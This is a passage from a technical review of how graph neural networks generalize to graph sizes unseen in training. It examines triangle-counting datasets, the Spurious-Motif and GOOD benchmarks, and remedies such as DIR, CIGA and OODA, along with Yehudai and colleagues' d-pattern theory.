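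The method works only if the training set contains the exceptions, because no weight can make up for an empty group. On a small-to-large split, reweighting graphs with 25 nodes can't produce one with 100, so the unfamiliar neighbourhoods and inflated activations remain. OOD-GNN also decorrelates the components of the learned vector regardless of what they represent. If a single component mixes size with structure, as the sums in a GIN readout easily do, making it independent of the other components doesn't separate size from structure. An improvement on larger graphs would be a reason to suspect a spurious cue, but it wouldn't show that the cue was size.

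### Larger graphs and newer architectures

The graphs in TRIANGLES have at most 100 nodes. Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on larger graphs in *GraphUniverse*, using a generator that controls the graphs' properties. Nodes belong to communities, which are groups with typical features and patterns of connection, and the same communities recur from graph to graph. The researchers trained models on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes. They treated triangle counting as a regression task and scored the models by average error.

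Only three of the architectures learned the task at the original sizes: GIN, GPS (a graph transformer, which combines message passing with attention between all pairs of nodes) and neural sheaf diffusion (NSD), which learns a separate transformation for each connection between nodes. GIN failed on larger graphs, while GPS and NSD continued to work. NSD ran out of memory on the largest graphs, so its result covers only those up to 400 nodes. Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude that traditional message-passing networks overfit to the graph sizes they train on.

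DeepSet, a structure-agnostic baseline, was among the models that didn't learn the task. Its failure suggests that the number of nodes alone doesn't predict the number of triangles in these graphs. A baseline with both $n$ and $m$ might do well, because the expected number of triangles should rise steeply with average degree, as in the random graphs above.

Van Langendonck and colleagues divide the average error by the average number of nodes, which is about 125 in training and about 325 and 625 in the two larger sets. This makes errors on the larger graphs look too small, because triangles don't increase in proportion to nodes. The generator sets the average degree separately from the size, and at a fixed average degree the expected number of triangles stays roughly constant as the graph grows (a heavy tail of very well-connected nodes would add some). An error of five triangles then looks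 five times smaller on the largest graphs than on the training graphs. GIN failed despite this advantage, so its failure is probably real and worse than its score suggests. The score for GPS stayed level, but its absolute error could have grown up to fivefold.

In a second task in the study, the same range of architectures learned to assign each node to its community, and performance fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs. If unfamiliar neighbourhoods generally disrupted the message-passing layers, this drop should have been larger. This suggests that the problem lies in the step that combines the nodes into a prediction for the whole graph. A network that adds up its nodes has to divide by $n$ in some form to recover the average degree. It learned to approximate that division on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, and nothing in training constrained the approximation on larger graphs. The comparison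 is only suggestive, because a node's own features also indicate its community, so the task may not depend much on the node's neighbours.

Whether this is a size shortcut depends partly on the definition. A GIN that has learned a faulty formula in $n$ and $m$ does predict from counts. But it would fail because the formula is inaccurate outside the training range, not because the relationship between the counts and the number of triangles had changed.

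### Negatives made from positives

Another way to study triangles is to ask whether a graph has any, using negative examples that are as similar as possible to the positives. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did this for triangles and five-node cycles. Their TRIANGLE and PENTAGON datasets have 750 graphs each, half of them positive. They make each negative graph by generating a positive one and removing one randomly chosen edge from every motif.

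The procedure matches the number of nodes but not the number of edges. Turning a graph with 12 triangles into a negative example removes up to 12 edges. How well the edge count predicts the label depends on how much it varies for other reasons.

In the smallest graphs, node and edge counts may be almost enough to predict the class. Suppose a positive graph has two motifs, each a triangle with a few extra nodes attached by one edge each, and at most one edge between the motifs. Each motif has as many edges as nodes, so $m - n$ is 0 or 1. Removing one edge from each triangle to make a negative graph lowers it to −2 or −1. The ranges don't overlap, so a count-only baseline would classify every such graph correctly. The value of $m - n$ also separates the classes in BA-2Motif when the size of the base varies. With a dozen motifs, many more links between them are possible, and these could hide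 the missing edges if their number varies enough.

The datasets are well suited to studying size because Zhang and colleagues can vary it in different ways. They vary the number of motifs per graph (from 2 or 3 up to 12 or 13 in TRIANGLE) and, separately, the number of nodes in each motif (also up to 12 or 13). In a triangle motif with 13 nodes, ten are not part of the triangle, so the second variation adds irrelevant nodes without changing the number of triangles. They also vary how often motifs connect, which changes only the edges. They train on one range and test on the others.

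Like Knyazev and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tell the network which nodes matter, but they do so by penalising it during training whenever its output is sensitive to nodes outside the triangles. The network receives no such guidance at test time, so the guidance can't leak the answer. For a graph attention network on TRIANGLE, this improved accuracy on unfamiliar ranges by 3.1% to 10.6% when the number of motifs changed and by 3.6% to 8.7% when their size changed, relative to the same network without guidance. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because for each range Zhang and colleagues report the largest gain among the three possible pairings with another range, and the largest of three noisy numbers tends to be positive even if guidance does nothing.

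Edge counts do not fully explain the scores within a single range. With 12 or 13 motifs per graph, an unguided GIN reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.99, while the graph attention network reaches 0.69 and GraphSAGE, another common message-passing network, reaches 0.60. This gap could be a sign of edge counting, because a dozen missing edges should be easy to detect for a network that sums over neighbours and harder for one that averages. But with 9 or 10 motifs all of these networks score 0.97 or 0.98, and edge counts do not explain why the averaging networks do so well there and so much worse with three more motifs.

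Breaking the triangles by swapping edges instead would remove the cue altogether. Each swap replaces an edge $a$–$b$ from a triangle and an edge $c$–$d$ from elsewhere in the graph with $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$. As long as the new edges don't close a triangle of their own, the swap removes that triangle, while the number of nodes, the number of edges and the degree of every node stay the same.

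## Tying size to the label on purpose in motif graphs and molecules

In the triangle datasets, nobody fixed in advance how node and edge counts relate to the label, so it is hard to tell whether a failing network relied on those counts. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a misleading cue in the training graphs. They then know what the shortcut is, how well it works in training and when it stops working.

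### A motif with a misleading base

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, did this with Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset of 18,000 graphs that remains in use, for example in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026). As in BA-2Motif, each graph consists of a motif and a base, and only the motif determines the label. The motifs are a cycle, a house and a crane. The bases are a tree, a ladder and a wheel (a ring of nodes that all connect to a central hub). If $C$ is the number of the motif (0, 1 or 2) and $S$ the number of the base, the training set follows

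$$P(S) = b \cdot \mathbb{1}(S = C) + \frac{1-b}{2} \cdot \mathbb{1}(S \neq C)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The bias $b$ is therefore the share of graphs in which a motif comes with its usual base. *TopInG* (2025) gives its range as 1/3 to 1. At 1/3, the base reveals nothing about the label. At 0.9, about 2,700 of the roughly 3,000 house graphs in the training set have a ladder, 150 have a tree and 150 have a wheel. In the test set, Wu and colleagues pair motifs and bases at random, so a network that learned to recognise ladders instead of houses is right one time in three.

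The planted cue is the shape of the base, but a model can also infer it from the node and edge counts. A tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, a ladder has $3n/2-2$ and a wheel has $2n-2$. With 20 nodes, these bases have 19, 28 and 38 edges, and the motif adds only a few more. A count-only baseline could therefore identify the base in most graphs and score close to $b$ on data like the training set. Using a mean readout doesn't remove the difference, since the average degree is close to 2 in a large tree, 3 in a ladder and 4 in a wheel.

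The bias would be a pure shape cue only if the bases had the same node and edge counts. Branching trees, paths and stars (a hub with leaves around it) of equal size would meet this condition, because they all have $n-1$ edges. With the actual bases, a network that relies on the cue may have learned to recognise ladders or to compare $m$ with $n$, and the test score would be the same either way.

The test graphs are also larger, averaging 89 nodes compared with 25 in training, because Wu and colleagues included large bases to widen the gap. This size difference exists at every value of $b$, including 1/3, where there is no cue to learn.

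Ordinary training (ERM) does badly even at $b=1/3$, where the base is uninformative. It reaches 43% on the test set there, 40% at 0.5, 39% at 0.7 and 34%, about chance, at 0.9. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, repeated the experiment and got higher scores, 59% at $b=0.33$ and 50% at 0.9. When they shuffled the training and test graphs together, so that the network saw large graphs in training, ERM reached 89%. Compared with that 89%, accuracy is about 30 points lower without any planted cue, and it falls only about 10 more as the bias rises to 0.9. Most of the failure on Spurious-Motif is therefore not due to the planted shortcut. Graph size is the most likely cause, because it is the main thing that still differs between training and test at $b=0.33$.

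### Two ways to split by size

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 11 datasets for testing GNNs on data unlike their training data, separates the two changes that Spurious-Motif combines. Its covariate splits change only $P(X)$, the distribution of the input graphs, while its concept splits change $P(Y \mid X)$, the link between graph and label. Gui and colleagues concede that a concept split always changes the inputs somewhat too, since tying size to the label also changes which motifs occur at which size.

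Four of the datasets for whole-graph prediction, including GOOD-Motif and GOOD-HIV, have both kinds of size split. GOOD-Motif is similar to Spurious-Motif but adds the path and the star as bases. In its size splits, the type of base is unrelated to the motif. GOOD-HIV contains about 41,000 real molecules, each labeled by whether it inhibits HIV replication. The size ranges of the covariate splits come from *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-Based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation* (Wang, Chang and Lin, 2024).

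| Covariate split by size | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif (nodes) | 6–45 | 20–75 | 68–155 |
| GOOD-HIV (atoms) | 17–222 | 15–16 | 2–14 |

The HIV split trains on large molecules and tests on small ones, the reverse of the motif split and of most size experiments. A low score on it therefore doesn't measure how a network handles larger molecules. With a sum readout, the activations shrink instead of growing, and a molecule of ten atoms is too small to contain many of the structures in the training set. Gui and colleagues also assume that the number of atoms doesn't determine whether a molecule inhibits HIV. If larger molecules are in fact more often active, the network can learn to use size as a cue even on this split, and the split no longer isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

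The concept splits deliberately tie graph size to the label. In GOOD-Motif, graphs fall into three size ranges, and the range is strongly correlated with the motif in training, weakly in validation and not at all in the test set. Gui and colleagues give exact rates only for the corresponding split by base graph. In that split, 99%, 97% and 95% of the graphs in the three training groups have one of the chosen pairings of base and motif (wheel with house, tree with cycle, or ladder with crane).

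Real molecules can't be edited to tie size to label, so GOOD-HIV is built by going through the dataset and assigning each molecule to a group with a probability that depends on its size and label. For example, graphs in a given size range are likely to enter the training set if their label is 0 and the test set if it is 1, so the link between size and label reverses between the two sets.

A concept split is the more direct test of a size shortcut. Suppose the small graphs in training mostly contain houses, the medium ones cycles and the large ones cranes. A rule based on counts works well on these graphs, but its accuracy drops to one in three on a test set where size and motif are unrelated, while a network that recognises the motif keeps its accuracy. If a network's accuracy does drop, unfamiliar neighbourhoods and inflated activations can explain little of it, because all the size ranges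 occur in training. The remaining alternative is that the network saw too few houses in large graphs to learn to find them there. The errors could distinguish this from a size shortcut, since a count rule would label a large house graph as a crane, whereas a network that merely misses the house would not be especially likely to choose that label.

### What ordinary training does on the four splits

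Gui and colleagues trained GIN on the motif graphs and, on the molecules, a variant of GIN with a virtual node that exchanges messages with all the atoms. They scored each network twice, once at the point in training where it did best on familiar validation data and once where it did best on shifted validation data. The motif scores are accuracies in percent, and the HIV scores are AUCs for ranking inhibitors above non-inhibitors, where guessing gives 50%.

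| Split by size | Familiar test data | Shifted test data, familiar validation | Shifted test data, shifted validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, covariate | 92.3 | 51.3 | 51.7 |
| GOOD-Motif, concept | 91.7 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| GOOD-HIV, covariate | 83.7 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| GOOD-HIV, concept | 88.1 | 44.8 | 63.3 |

The clearest sign of a size shortcut in these results is the 44.8% on GOOD-HIV. A network that couldn't tell inhibitors from non-inhibitors among the new molecules would score about 50%. A lower score means that it tends to rank non-inhibitors above inhibitors, as it would if it relied on a cue whose link with the label had reversed. The score on familiar data also suggests a shortcut, since 88.1% is well above the 80.9% that the network reaches on a random split with no planted link, although the two splits contain different molecules, which makes the comparison less exact.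 The cue could also be something that rises with the number of atoms, such as the number of rings, because sorting by size reverses its link with the label too.

Using shifted validation data to choose when to stop training raises the AUC from 44.8% to 63.3% without any remedy, a larger gain than any of the remedies below adds on top of it. A lab that has a few molecules whose labels relate to size differently may do better to use them for validation than to change the training method.

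On the motif graphs, GIN loses about twice as many points to unfamiliar sizes in the covariate split (41) as to the planted size cue in the concept split (21). The covariate split has no size shortcut to learn, because size is unrelated to the motif there. The 21-point drop is what GIN would lose if it guessed from size alone on about 36% of the test graphs and classified the rest as well as familiar ones.

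The readout may account for much of the covariate failure. Wang and colleagues say the standard networks for these datasets end by averaging over the nodes. A five-node motif makes up 20% of a graph with 25 nodes but under 5% of one with 110, so its effect on the mean falls to less than a quarter of what it was. Large neighbourhoods could also contribute to the failure on some bases. The hub of a wheel or star is a neighbour of every other node in the base, so it can have over 100 neighbours in the test graphs, compared with at most about 40 in training. Ladders and paths have no such hubs. The benchmark pools the scores for all bases, so they don't show whether accuracy collapses everywhere or only on bases with a hub.

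### Searching for the subgraph that sets the label

If the motif determines the label, a network could find the motif first and then classify it without looking at anything else. The remedy of Wu and colleagues, DIR (Discovering Invariant Rationales), works this way. One GNN scores the edges and keeps the top fraction $r$ as the presumed cause, and another GNN predicts the label from this kept part. During training, DIR combines the kept part of one graph with the discarded parts of others. If $R_s$ is the loss when the discarded part is $s$, it minimises

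$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda \, \text{Var}_s(R_s)$$

The variance is high if the prediction depends on which base the motif came with. A separate classifier predicts the label from the discarded part alone, and its output adjusts the main prediction during training to reduce the pressure on the main network to learn the bias. At test time, the prediction uses only the kept part.

In Wu and colleagues' own experiment, DIR is 4 to 6 points more accurate than ERM at every bias, but its accuracy is still only 47% without bias and 40% at $b=0.9$. It also seldom finds the motif, since on average only about 1.3 of the five highest-ranked elements in its subgraph belong to the motif without bias, and 1.0 at $b=0.9$.

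Chen and colleagues, who developed CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph Learning), stated more carefully what such a search has to assume. In their model, a hidden cause $C$ determines the label and produces a subgraph $G_c$. Another hidden variable, $S$, produces the rest of the graph, $G_s$, and varies with the environment $E$, the conditions under which the graphs were collected. Size belongs to $G_s$. The label can become linked to $S$ because $C$ influences $S$, as in Spurious-Motif, where the motif determines which base is likely. The link can also arise because the label itself influences $S$, which is closer to how Gui and colleagues select molecules.

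CIGA also assumes that graphs with the same label are more alike in $C$ than in $S$, or $H(C \mid Y) \leq H(S \mid Y)$ in terms of entropy. In Spurious-Motif, the label determines the kind of motif, so the motif's entropy given the label is 0. The entropy of the kind of base given the label is 1.58 bits at $b=1/3$ and 0.57 bits at $b=0.9$, so the assumption holds. It could fail for molecules if several unrelated chemical groups produce the same effect and the active molecules all happen to be similar in size.

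The ideal objective is to extract a subgraph $\hat{G}_c$ that carries as much information about the label as possible and is independent of the environment:

$$\max_{f,\,g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \perp E, \quad \hat{G}_c = g(G)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $g$ is the GNN that extracts the subgraph and $f$ is the one that classifies it. The environments are usually unknown, so the first version of CIGA replaces the independence condition. It requires that the subgraphs extracted from two graphs with the same label share as much information as possible, within a size limit $s_c$:

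$$\hat{G}_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c| \leq s_c} I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$

In practice, contrastive training does this by pulling together the vectors of subgraphs with the same label and pushing apart those with different labels. A house on a ladder and a house on a wheel share only the house, so the extractor does best by keeping it. Without the limit $s_c$, the extractor could keep the whole graph.

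The right limit is seldom known, so the second version drops it. This version also trains a classifier on the discarded part and rewards accurate label predictions from that part, as long as they are no better than those from the kept part. If the extractor wrongly keeps a piece of the ladder, the discarded part contains less information about the label, so the reward favours leaving the ladder out. Chen and colleagues prove that solutions to either version have the smallest possible worst-case error over all environments. The proof assumes that the kept subgraph and the full graph each determine the hidden variables behind them, and that every training environment supplies the same number of graphs.

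DIR and CIGA both keep a fixed share of the graph in these experiments, so the size of the part they keep still depends on the size of the graph. On Spurious-Motif, DIR keeps 25% of the edges, which is about 9 in the average training graph and 33 in the average test graph. A house motif has only six edges, so even if DIR ranks all of them first, it also keeps at least 27 edges of the base in the average test graph. The final classifier can still infer the graph's size from the number of kept edges.

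### How CIGA does on graphs with several planted cues

Chen and colleagues first showed how existing training methods fail. Their GCN has to tell houses from cycles while several other features correlate with the label. Houses mostly occur with a hexagon, and in some versions most nodes are green in house graphs and blue in cycle graphs. Other versions also change the graph size. They trained the GCN with ERM and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

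Accuracy fell steeply under both methods as the cues became stronger. Size shifts made the results vary more between runs, even when the other cues were weak. Shortcuts, which Chen and colleagues blame for ERM's failures, don't easily explain this variation, because weak cues offer little to exploit. The variation fits better with the idea that training never determined how the network behaves on larger graphs, leaving that behaviour largely arbitrary.

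On Spurious-Motif, they compared CIGA with ERM, IRM, DIR and ASAP, a method that selects parts of the graph but doesn't treat misleading cues specially. The scores are test accuracies in percent.

| Method | $b=0.33$ | $b=0.6$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 |
| IRM | 57.2 | 61.7 | 45.7 |
| DIR | 58.7 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| ASAP | 64.9 | 64.9 | 57.3 |
| CIGA, first version | 71.1 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
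| CIGA, second version | 77.3 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

The second version of CIGA beats ERM by 18 points at $b=0.33$ and by 14 at the higher biases. The gain is largest at $b=0.33$, where there is no misleading link to remove, so much of the benefit probably comes from discarding irrelevant nodes in large graphs, as with the attention weights on TRIANGLES. ASAP's scores support this, since it improves on ERM at every bias just by selecting parts of the graph. In a harder version of the test, which also has a cue in the node features, CIGA scores 54% at $b=0.9$ and ERM scores 41%.

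DIR is less accurate than ERM in this table, although it beat ERM in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Accuracies vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 9 to 15 points for DIR and 3 to 9 for the second version of CIGA, so rankings from a single paper are unreliable.

### Do gains on motif graphs carry over to molecules?

The table below compares ERM with the main remedies on the size splits. The figures for the covariate splits come from Wang and colleagues, and those for the concept splits come from Gui and colleagues. All scores use shifted validation data. A dash means neither paper reports a score.

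| Method | Motif, covariate | HIV, covariate | Motif, concept | HIV, concept | Does a gain on motif graphs carry over to HIV? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.7 | 59.9 | 70.8 | 63.3 | (baseline) |
| IRM | 51.4 | 59.0 | 69.8 | 59.9 | No gain on motifs |
| VREx | 52.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 60.2 | No |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 61.4 | No |
| DANN | 51.5 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 65.3 | No gain on motifs |
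| Deep Coral | 53.7 | 60.1 | 70.5 | 62.3 | Hardly |
| Mixup | 51.5 | 59.0 | 67.8 | 64.9 | No gain on motifs |
| DIR | 52.3 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 72.6 | No; it helps HIV only where it hurts motifs |
| GSAT | 53.2 | 58.1 | – | – | No |
| CIGA | 49.1 | 59.6 | – | – | No gain on motifs |
| DropNode | 54.1 | 58.5 | – | – | No |
| MaskFeature | 52.2 | 62.3 | – | – | Gains on both, but tiny on motifs |
| AIA | 55.9 | 61.6 | – | – | Partly, within the noise |
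| OODA | 60.8 | 66.5 | – | – | Yes |

IRM, VREx and GroupDRO all use differences between training environments. VREx penalises unequal losses across environments, and GroupDRO concentrates on the environment with the highest loss. None of them beats ERM by more than a point in any column. In the covariate split of the motif graphs, size has no link with the label, so there is no misleading link for these methods to detect. In the concept splits there is one, but Gui and colleagues deliberately made it similar in all the training environments, which leaves these methods little difference to use. They give the rates only for the split by base, where they are 99%, 97% and 95%.

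DANN and Deep Coral make the vectors from different environments more similar, and Mixup blends pairs of training graphs. DANN's gain on HIV's covariate split is doubtful because Gui and colleagues report 58.7% for DANN on the same split, below ERM. DropNode and MaskFeature randomly hide nodes or node features during training, while AIA learns which parts of a graph to change. AIA gains 4 points on motifs and 2 on HIV, but both gains are less than twice the uncertainty implied by the reported variation between runs.

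CIGA's gain on Spurious-Motif doesn't carry over to GOOD-Motif, where it scores slightly below ERM. This could be a matter of tuning, since Wang and colleagues used CIGA's default settings, which may keep the wrong share of these graphs. Chen and colleagues' own results on molecules are not much better. On the size split of DrugOOD, a drug discovery benchmark, ERM has an AUC of 66.7%, CIGA 67.8% and ERM on shuffled data 85.8%. CIGA recovers about one of the 19 points between the two ERM results. It does better relative to ERM on four older collections of molecules and proteins. GSAT, the method of *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022), also searches for a subgraph, and it shows a small gain on motifs but a small loss on HIV.

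DIR's results on the HIV concept split are what we would expect if it stopped the network from using size. It lowers the AUC on familiar molecules from 88.1% to 79.2%, close to what ERM achieves without a planted link, and raises it on shifted ones from 63.3% to 72.6%. On the motif graphs, DIR loses 19 points on familiar data and 14 on shifted data, so it seems mostly to miss the motif there. On GOOD-PCBA, a collection of 128 other biological tests on molecules, DIR scores best on the size concept split but below ERM on the covariate split. This supports the view that DIR weakens misleading links but doesn't help with unfamiliar sizes.

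OODA is Wang and colleagues' own method and the only one with clear gains on both covariate splits. It doesn't look for a causal subgraph at all. Instead, it trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into graphs step by step, and adds the generated graphs to the training set. A classifier steers the generation so that each new graph keeps the pattern belonging to its label. A parameter $\lambda$ makes unusual graphs more likely, because the model samples from a distribution proportional to

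$$p(G, y)^{\,1-\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $p(G,y)$ is the probability of graph $G$ with label $y$ in the training data. At $\lambda = 0.04$ the exponent is 0.8, so a graph that was a thousand times rarer than another becomes only about 250 times rarer.

OODA's gain probably doesn't come from removing a size shortcut. On the motif split, Wang and colleagues report that each 0.01 added to $\lambda$ corresponds to one more node, and they tried values up to 0.05. The generated graphs therefore have at most about 50 nodes, fewer than the smallest test graph has. On the HIV split, the same step makes the molecules about ten atoms smaller, which moves them toward the sizes in the test set. On both splits, the network trains on a slightly wider range of sizes.

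A concept split would be a harder test for OODA because the classifier that steers the generation learns from the original training graphs. If that classifier relies on size, the generated graphs will reproduce the misleading link between size and label. Wang and colleagues report that the generated motif graphs keep their label's pattern with an expected probability above 0.95, but that probability comes from a classifier trained on the same data, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

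### Do real molecules have a causal subgraph?

A subgraph search rests on the assumption that the part of a molecule that determines its label can be separated from the rest. Wu and colleagues argue that it commonly can, with functional groups (small arrangements of atoms with a characteristic chemical behaviour) as the cause and the carbon structure as the remainder. Chen and colleagues also say that a functional group or other part of the molecule can usually describe certain of its properties. Wang and colleagues, however, suggest that a clean separation may be inherently infeasible, which is part of their case for OODA.

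Wu and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, a graph with several houses arranged in a ring, where the arrangement is the misleading cue. Cutting the ring to remove the cue also destroys some of the houses. They place such cases outside the scope of their method. In Chen and colleagues' framework, the extracted $G_c$ need not be a literal piece of the input and may have its own hidden node and edge features. This answers the objection in principle, but makes it harder to tell what the method has discarded. Their experiments, however, use extractors that select parts of the graph.

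The settings that worked best for DIR also raise doubts about the separation. Wu and colleagues kept 80% of the bonds on the HIV molecules, compared with 25% of the edges on Spurious-Motif. If a small functional group determined the label, a much smaller share should be enough. On their version of the HIV dataset, which has no deliberate size split, DIR beat ERM by less than one point.

The objection seems especially strong for solubility, which depends on the whole molecule, including its size. In GOOD-ZINC, where models predict solubility as a number, DIR's average error is more than twice that of ERM on both size splits (0.55 against 0.24 on the covariate split and 0.29 against 0.14 on the concept split). Gui and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of predicting numbers, and the data can't rule that out. But a method that discards most of a molecule should also do badly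 when the whole molecule matters, and in that case treating size as a shortcut would be a mistake.

Even when a subgraph determines the label, it may come in several pieces. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2024) includes a dataset called SUMotif, in which two motifs together determine the label. The motifs attach to the base graph at separate random points, so an extractor that selects a single connected piece finds only one of them. A drug that needs two distant groups to bind to its target would pose the same problem.

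### Asking people which part matters

A person who knows the subject can sometimes identify which part of a graph should determine the label. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, the 2026 paper whose digit graphs illustrated simplicity bias above, uses human feedback on a network's explanations to steer it away from shortcuts. This method suits cues found in a specific part of the graph. For example, if the explanation for a house graph highlights the ladder, a person can see and mark the error.

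Size isn't located in any one part of a graph. If a network with a sum readout counts 100 nodes, each node contributes 1% of the total, so the explanation highlights them all faintly and evenly, with nothing obvious to mark as wrong. People could easily mistake it for an unclear explanation of a correct rule. Feedback is more useful here if people mark the part that should matter and training penalises sensitivity to everything else, as Zhang and colleagues did with triangles. The output of a count rule changes with every added or removed node, so training would penalise the rule even if nobody had noticed it. For HIV inhibition, the marking would require a chemist who knows which chemical groups are responsible, and the network would still not have been trained on unfamiliar sizes.

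## Random graphs whose neighbourhoods change with size

On GOOD-Motif's covariate split, GIN lost 41 points on larger graphs even though size was unrelated to the label in training. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, attribute such failures to neighbourhoods that occur only in the larger graphs. This explanation does not require the model to have learned a rule based on node or edge counts.

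### Defining d-patterns

Yehudai and colleagues describe a neighbourhood by its $d$-pattern, which they define recursively. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature $c_v$. Its $d$-pattern combines its own $(d-1)$-pattern with the multiset of its neighbours' $(d-1)$-patterns:

$$p^{(0)}(v) = c_v, \qquad p^{(d)}(v) = \left(p^{(d-1)}(v),\ \{p^{(d-1)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

In a small example graph, nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and a fourth node, T, is attached to C. If all nodes start with the same feature, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, and its 2-pattern adds its neighbours' degrees.

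| Node | 1-pattern | 2-pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2, with neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| B | 2 | 2, with neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 | 3, with neighbours of degree 1, 2 and 2 |
| T | 1 | 1, with a neighbour of degree 3 |

Attaching a fifth node to T raises its degree to 2, which changes the 2-patterns of both T and C. The 2-pattern of A stays the same, but its 3-pattern changes because C is its neighbour. The same addition therefore affects more nodes in a deeper network.

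Yehudai and colleagues prove that a GNN with $d$ layers gives the same output to any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern. They also prove that for any finite list of $d$-patterns and any choice of outputs for them, some GNN with $d+2$ layers produces those outputs.

### A perfect fit that fails on every large graph

Their main theorem uses this freedom. Suppose a GNN with $d$ layers solves a graph-level task at all sizes, and every large test graph contains at least one node whose $d$-pattern never occurs in the training distribution. Then there is another GNN, at most three layers deeper, that is right on every training graph but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. The proof assumes both distributions contain finitely many different graphs.

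The construction takes a network that works and adds one number to each node's vector, which is 0 if the node's pattern occurs in training and 1 if it doesn't. The sum readout adds these numbers up, so the total is 0 for a training graph and at least 1 for a test graph. The final layer multiplies the total by a huge constant, so on test graphs it outweighs the rest of the prediction.

The theorem is about regression, but the same construction would work for two classes, where the alarm could push every large graph into the same class. Such a network would look the same as one with a size threshold on a small-to-large split, but a size-matched sample would distinguish them because the alarm never goes off within the training range.

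A second theorem covers predictions for single nodes. If nodes with certain patterns make up just under 1% of the nodes in small graphs and 60% of those in large ones, there is a GNN with under 1% error on the small graphs and 60% error on the large ones.

Neither theorem shows that training finds such a network. The main theorem assumes that a good solution also exists, and training could just as well find that one. Almost any flexible model has settings that fit its training data but fail on inputs unlike that data. Maehara and NT (2021), in *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters*, likewise note that these results concern which solutions exist, not how training could find them.

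For one very simple network, however, Yehudai and colleagues do work out where training ends up. The task is to count edges, every node has the feature 1, and the network has a single linear layer and a sum readout. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for a node and its neighbours, and a constant $b$, the prediction for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges is

$$n(w_1 + b) + 2m\,w_2$$

This is right for all graphs only if $w_1 + b = 0$ and $w_2 = 1/2$. But if every training graph has the same ratio of edges to nodes, many other settings also fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent stops at the setting closest to its starting point, which is practically never the right one when the start is random.

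If every training graph has twice as many edges as nodes and all the weights start at zero, training ends at $w_1 = b = 1/9$ and $w_2 = 4/9$, so the network predicts $(2n + 8m)/9$. This prediction is exact for graphs of any size with an average degree of 4. For a graph with 100 nodes and 2,000 edges, the network predicts 1,800.

So the network fails when the average degree changes, but not when only the size changes. It also uses the number of nodes as a partial substitute for the number of edges, as a size shortcut would. In this example, "unfamiliar neighbourhoods" and "a count rule" are two descriptions of the same mistake.

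Training on graphs with different ratios of edges to nodes removes the problem for this network. Yehudai and colleagues say that simple penalties on the weights won't help in general. But their calculation implies that a penalty on the weights' absolute values favours the right solution whenever the average degree is above 1, as it is in every connected graph with more than two nodes.

### Fixed edge probability against fixed degree

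The experiments with deeper networks use random graphs in which each pair of nodes has the same chance $p$ of an edge. Training graphs have 40 to 50 nodes and $p = 0.3$, so a node has about 13 neighbours. Test graphs have 100 nodes, so a node has about 30 neighbours if $p$ stays at 0.3. Halving $p$ to 0.15 reduces this to about 15, close to the number in training.

In the student-teacher tasks, a network with random weights (the teacher) labels the graphs or nodes, and a second network learns to reproduce the labels. This guarantees that some solution works for graphs of all sizes. The other tasks are to predict the number of edges in a graph and the degree of each node. The table gives the average errors on 100-node graphs for three-layer networks, either GIN or a similar GNN that also sums over neighbours.

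| Task | Summing GNN, $p=0.3$ | Summing GNN, $p=0.15$ | GIN, $p=0.3$ | GIN, $p=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-teacher, per graph | 18,000 | 0.04 | 5,487 | 0.04 |
| Number of edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 | 420,000 | 6.7 |
| Student-teacher, per node | 3,500 | 0.02 | 1,384 | 0.96 |
| Degree of each node | 348 | 0.0012 | 73 | 0.33 |

The paper calls these errors squared losses in one place and relative errors in another. For the edge count, they only make sense as squared losses, because a relative error of 5.1 would mean missing by five times the true number, which would not be a success. As squared losses, they imply that the summing GNN is typically off by about 1,340 edges out of 1,485 at $p=0.3$, and by about 2 out of 743 at $p=0.15$.

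The number of nodes can't explain the difference between the columns, because all the test graphs have 100 nodes. The number of edges could, since the graphs with $p=0.3$ have twice as many edges and therefore larger sums in the readout. But the gap is just as wide in the per-node tasks, which have no readout. This is the best evidence here for the neighbourhood explanation, although the sums over each node's neighbours also fall outside the training range when degrees double.

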